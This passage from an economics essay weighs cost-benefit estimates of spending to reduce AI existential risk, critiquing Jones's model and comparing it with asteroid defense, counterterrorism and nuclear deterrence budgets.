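Jones uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a benchmark. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly because people limited their activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Since many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high, a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones concedes that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. The economist Danial Lashkari notes in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”* that the costs of fighting Covid-19 were well defined, while it is less clear what an investment against AI risk would consist of. Many proposals would also change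 how companies develop AI, so they might slow progress, and that loss would not appear in any safety budget.

The $100,000 is what removing the risk would be worth, not what a government should spend. That depends on how well the spending works. Jones's model divides the risk into a part that money can't affect and a part that shrinks as spending rises:

remaining risk = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

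Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the avoidable share of it, x is spending and α is how well the spending works. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, half of it is avoidable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. Jones calculates that the best level of spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year. He also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the avoidable share and the effectiveness of spending. In 65 percent of them the best level was at least 1 percent of GDP a year, or about $290 billion, and in 33 percent it was zero. The average best level was 8.1 percent of GDP. The 65 percent depends on the ranges of values Jones chose, so it isn't the probability that such spending is justified.

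These figures look too high even on the draft's own assumptions. Jones calculates that removing all of the avoidable risk in the baseline case would be worth 60 percent of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158 percent of a year's GDP, and it would remove only part of that risk. The model seems to compare one year's cost with the effect of ten years' spending, the kind of mismatch that Posner warned about in his tsunami example. If the cost also covers ten years, the first dollar in the baseline case buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best level of spending is zero. (The first money spent removes avoidable risk at a rate of 69 percent per year's GDP, and 0.69 × 0.6 is about 0.42.)

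That doesn't mean the current level is right. Jones also gives a simpler calculation, equivalent to the earlier rule E = a × P × L. He thinks it plausible that 1 percent more spending would lower the risk by at least 0.01 percent, which makes *a* 0.01. With a risk of 1 percent and 340 million lives worth $10 million each, E is $340 billion. Jones presents this as at least 1.8 percent of GDP every year, but the $340 billion has to cover the whole period. Spread over ten years, it would be $34 billion a year, or about 0.1 percent of GDP. This is far below his headline figures but still four times the broad total for AI safety.

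The most important factor here is how effective the spending would be, which nobody knows. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's baseline case, the same amount would lower the risk from AI by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of that minimum. Jones is a little more cautious in the published chapter than in the January draft. In the draft, Jones called spending at least 1 percent of GDP "optimal" in most scenarios, but in the abstract of the published chapter Jones says only that it "can be justified".

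*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* says the study recommends spending between 1 and 8 percent of GDP, but omits that the best amount is zero in a third of the simulations. The reader who set the $10 million against the charities' $5,000 was comparing different things, because the first is how much Americans would pay for their own safety and the second is what it costs to save someone else's life.

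Shulman and Thornley's package shows why both comparisons can matter. It would cost about $2.2 million per American life saved, which is a good buy for a government willing to pay $7 million. Worldwide, cutting the risk of losing 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points would save 5 million lives on average, at $80,000 each. A donor who wants only to save as many people alive today as possible should prefer the charities, unless the package works at least 16 times better than assumed. A government deciding how much its citizens should pay to protect themselves has no reason to use the charities' figure.

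### Programs with one purpose

Another way to avoid apportionment is to compare programs that have little joint cost. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025), a response to Jones, uses asteroid defense as an example. In 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid to test whether it could deflect a dangerous one. Chevalier estimates that the United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defense from 2015 to 2024, but generously assumes $3 billion. She puts the yearly risk of an asteroid strike fatal to the country, or a substantial part of it, at 2.4 in a million and guesses that the program has halved it. Over ten years, this reduces the risk by 12 in a million, saving about 4,000 lives on average in a population of 340 million. The cost is about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the value Jones would use.

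Chevalier concludes that Americans may be much less willing to pay to prevent extinction than the value of a statistical life suggests. They may not think of extinction as the sum of individual deaths, or may not understand very small probabilities. Other countries also benefit from NASA's work, but most contribute almost nothing to it. All of these explanations could apply to AI.

But as with nuclear deterrence, a low average cost per life may only mean the protection was a bargain. Chevalier's calculation is also too favorable to the program because it counts every strike as killing all 340 million Americans, when about two-fifths of the risk comes from smaller asteroids that could destroy a city. Without the smaller asteroids, the cost rises to about $1.2 million per life.

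Asteroid defense suits this kind of comparison because it has one main purpose, astronomers can estimate how often asteroids hit Earth, and engineers can test whether deflection works. NASA's spending also doesn't affect how many asteroids head toward Earth. Few military programs have all these qualities.

The FBI spent about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. Mueller and Stewart calculate that if this spending removed 90 percent of the risk, it would break even by protecting against one attack on the scale of September 11 every 60 years. They think some readers will find that plausible, although they judged the $75 billion increase harshly. Stewart and Mueller (2012) compare ways of protecting airliners. Armed air marshals cost $1.2 billion a year, while fitting every American airliner with a second barrier in front of the cockpit would cost $13.5 million a year. The marshals would have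 to prevent about 89 times as much harm to be equally good value. Because both measures have nearly the same purpose, they can be compared without putting a dollar value on life.

For nuclear war, the closest equivalent may be the government's programs to secure nuclear material and verify arms control, which have few other purposes. The two largest account for $2.6 billion of the 2027 request, about 1.4 times what philanthropists may give to AI safety in 2026, compared with Lee's ratio of 8,000. The smaller ratio is no better a guide to what the United States will pay to prevent nuclear war, because it leaves out the entire nuclear arsenal. Single-purpose programs are easy to price partly because they are unusual, and an analyst who studies only them will miss most of what a military does.

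Comparing increments is often more useful. To decide whether to buy a thirteenth Columbia-class submarine, the Navy needs to know only that boat's added cost and its effect on the risk of war. It doesn't need to assign the boat a share of the cost of the existing headquarters. This comparison can't show whether the first 12 submarines were worthwhile.

### A range instead of one figure

If a decision does concern a whole mission, an analyst can report its incremental and stand-alone costs and leave the joint cost undivided. In the earlier example, deterring a great-power war had an incremental cost of 30 and a stand-alone cost of 60. If preventing that war is worth less than 30, the government should drop the mission. If it is worth more than 60, the mission would be worth buying alone. Between those figures, the mission is worth keeping only as long as the government keeps the rest of the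 forces for other missions.

A range of costs also shows when the accounting matters. Suppose again that a nuclear war would kill 34 million Americans. At the low figure for preventing one, $67 billion a year, the spending would break even if it reduced the risk by 0.014 percentage points a year. At the high figure, $380 billion, it would have to reduce the risk by 0.08 points. How bombers and overhead are counted therefore doesn't change the conclusion for someone who thinks the forces remove 0.25 points of risk, since the benefits exceed the cost at both figures, but it does for someone who thinks they remove 0.05 points, since the benefits then exceed the cost only at the low figure.

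Each cost should be divided by the risk reduction it pays for. Suppose a separate force for deterring the great-power war would remove 1 percentage point of risk. If the forces for the other two missions already deter some attacks, adding this mission to them might remove only another 0.4 points. The stand-alone cost of 60 is then 60 per point, while the incremental cost of 30 is 75 per point. Dividing both costs by the same risk reduction would wrongly make the incremental spending seem like better value.

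### Several catastrophes at once

Even a perfect analysis of one catastrophe may give the wrong result when there are others. Suppose a country faces five dangers. It would give up 30 percent of its income to remove any one of them, and removing each would cost 25 percent. Each project passes a cost-benefit test, but all five together would cost 125 percent of the country's income. After paying for just three, the country would have only a quarter of its income left, and giving up more would hurt much more than the first payment did.

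Martin and Pindyck (2014) show formally in *Averting Catastrophes* that people would pay less to avert several catastrophes together than the sum of what they would pay to avert each one. In one of their examples with three catastrophes, the benefit of averting the first is far above the cost, while the benefit of averting either of the others is only somewhat above the cost. A country that could avert only one should choose the first, and averting all three would be better still. But the best choice is to avert the second and third and leave the first unaverted. The country could not identify this choice by ranking the three projects on their separate benefits and costs.

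The value of averting one catastrophe also depends on the other catastrophes people face. Martin and Pindyck find that if other disasters threaten to make people poorer, those who are sufficiently averse to risk will pay more to avert this one, because a further loss would hurt them more. Risks of death can have the opposite effect, since protecting people from a nuclear war is worth less if a pandemic is likely to kill them anyway.

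Small projects can be compared without dividing the budget, provided there aren't too many of them. The $10 billion increments are each about 0.03 percent of GDP, so Congress can reasonably apply break-even analysis to them separately. Air marshals can be compared with cockpit barriers for the same reason. Jones's average of 8 percent of GDP is too large to treat this way. If four other dangers each justified as much spending, the five would take 40 percent of GDP, and people that much poorer would put a lower dollar value on reducing their risk of death. The incremental and stand-alone costs of a large military mission are still correct, but the mission's benefit changes when the government also pays to remove other dangers.

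### What still has to be estimated

All of these methods require a judgment about how many people a catastrophe would kill, whose deaths count and how long the protection lasts. Most also require a value of life. Comparing two programs that prevent the same deaths does not, but it still requires an estimate of how much each program reduces the risk.

Break-even analysis still requires someone to judge whether the program could achieve the required reduction. That is easier than estimating the exact reduction, and sometimes the answer is obvious, as when a program would have to prevent 750 terrorist attacks a year. It is less obvious whether $10 billion would lower the yearly risk of nuclear war by 0.002 percentage points. Nobody could confirm a change that small from the historical record.

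Forecasters could at least estimate how much a specific $10 billion defense program and a specific $10 billion AI safety program would each change the risk over the next ten years, as they have for policies such as better crisis communications. If they thought the defense program would remove between 0.0001 and 0.001 points a year and the AI safety program between 0.005 and 0.05, the choice would be clear despite a tenfold uncertainty about each. If the ranges overlapped, dividing the defense budget more carefully would not show which program was better.
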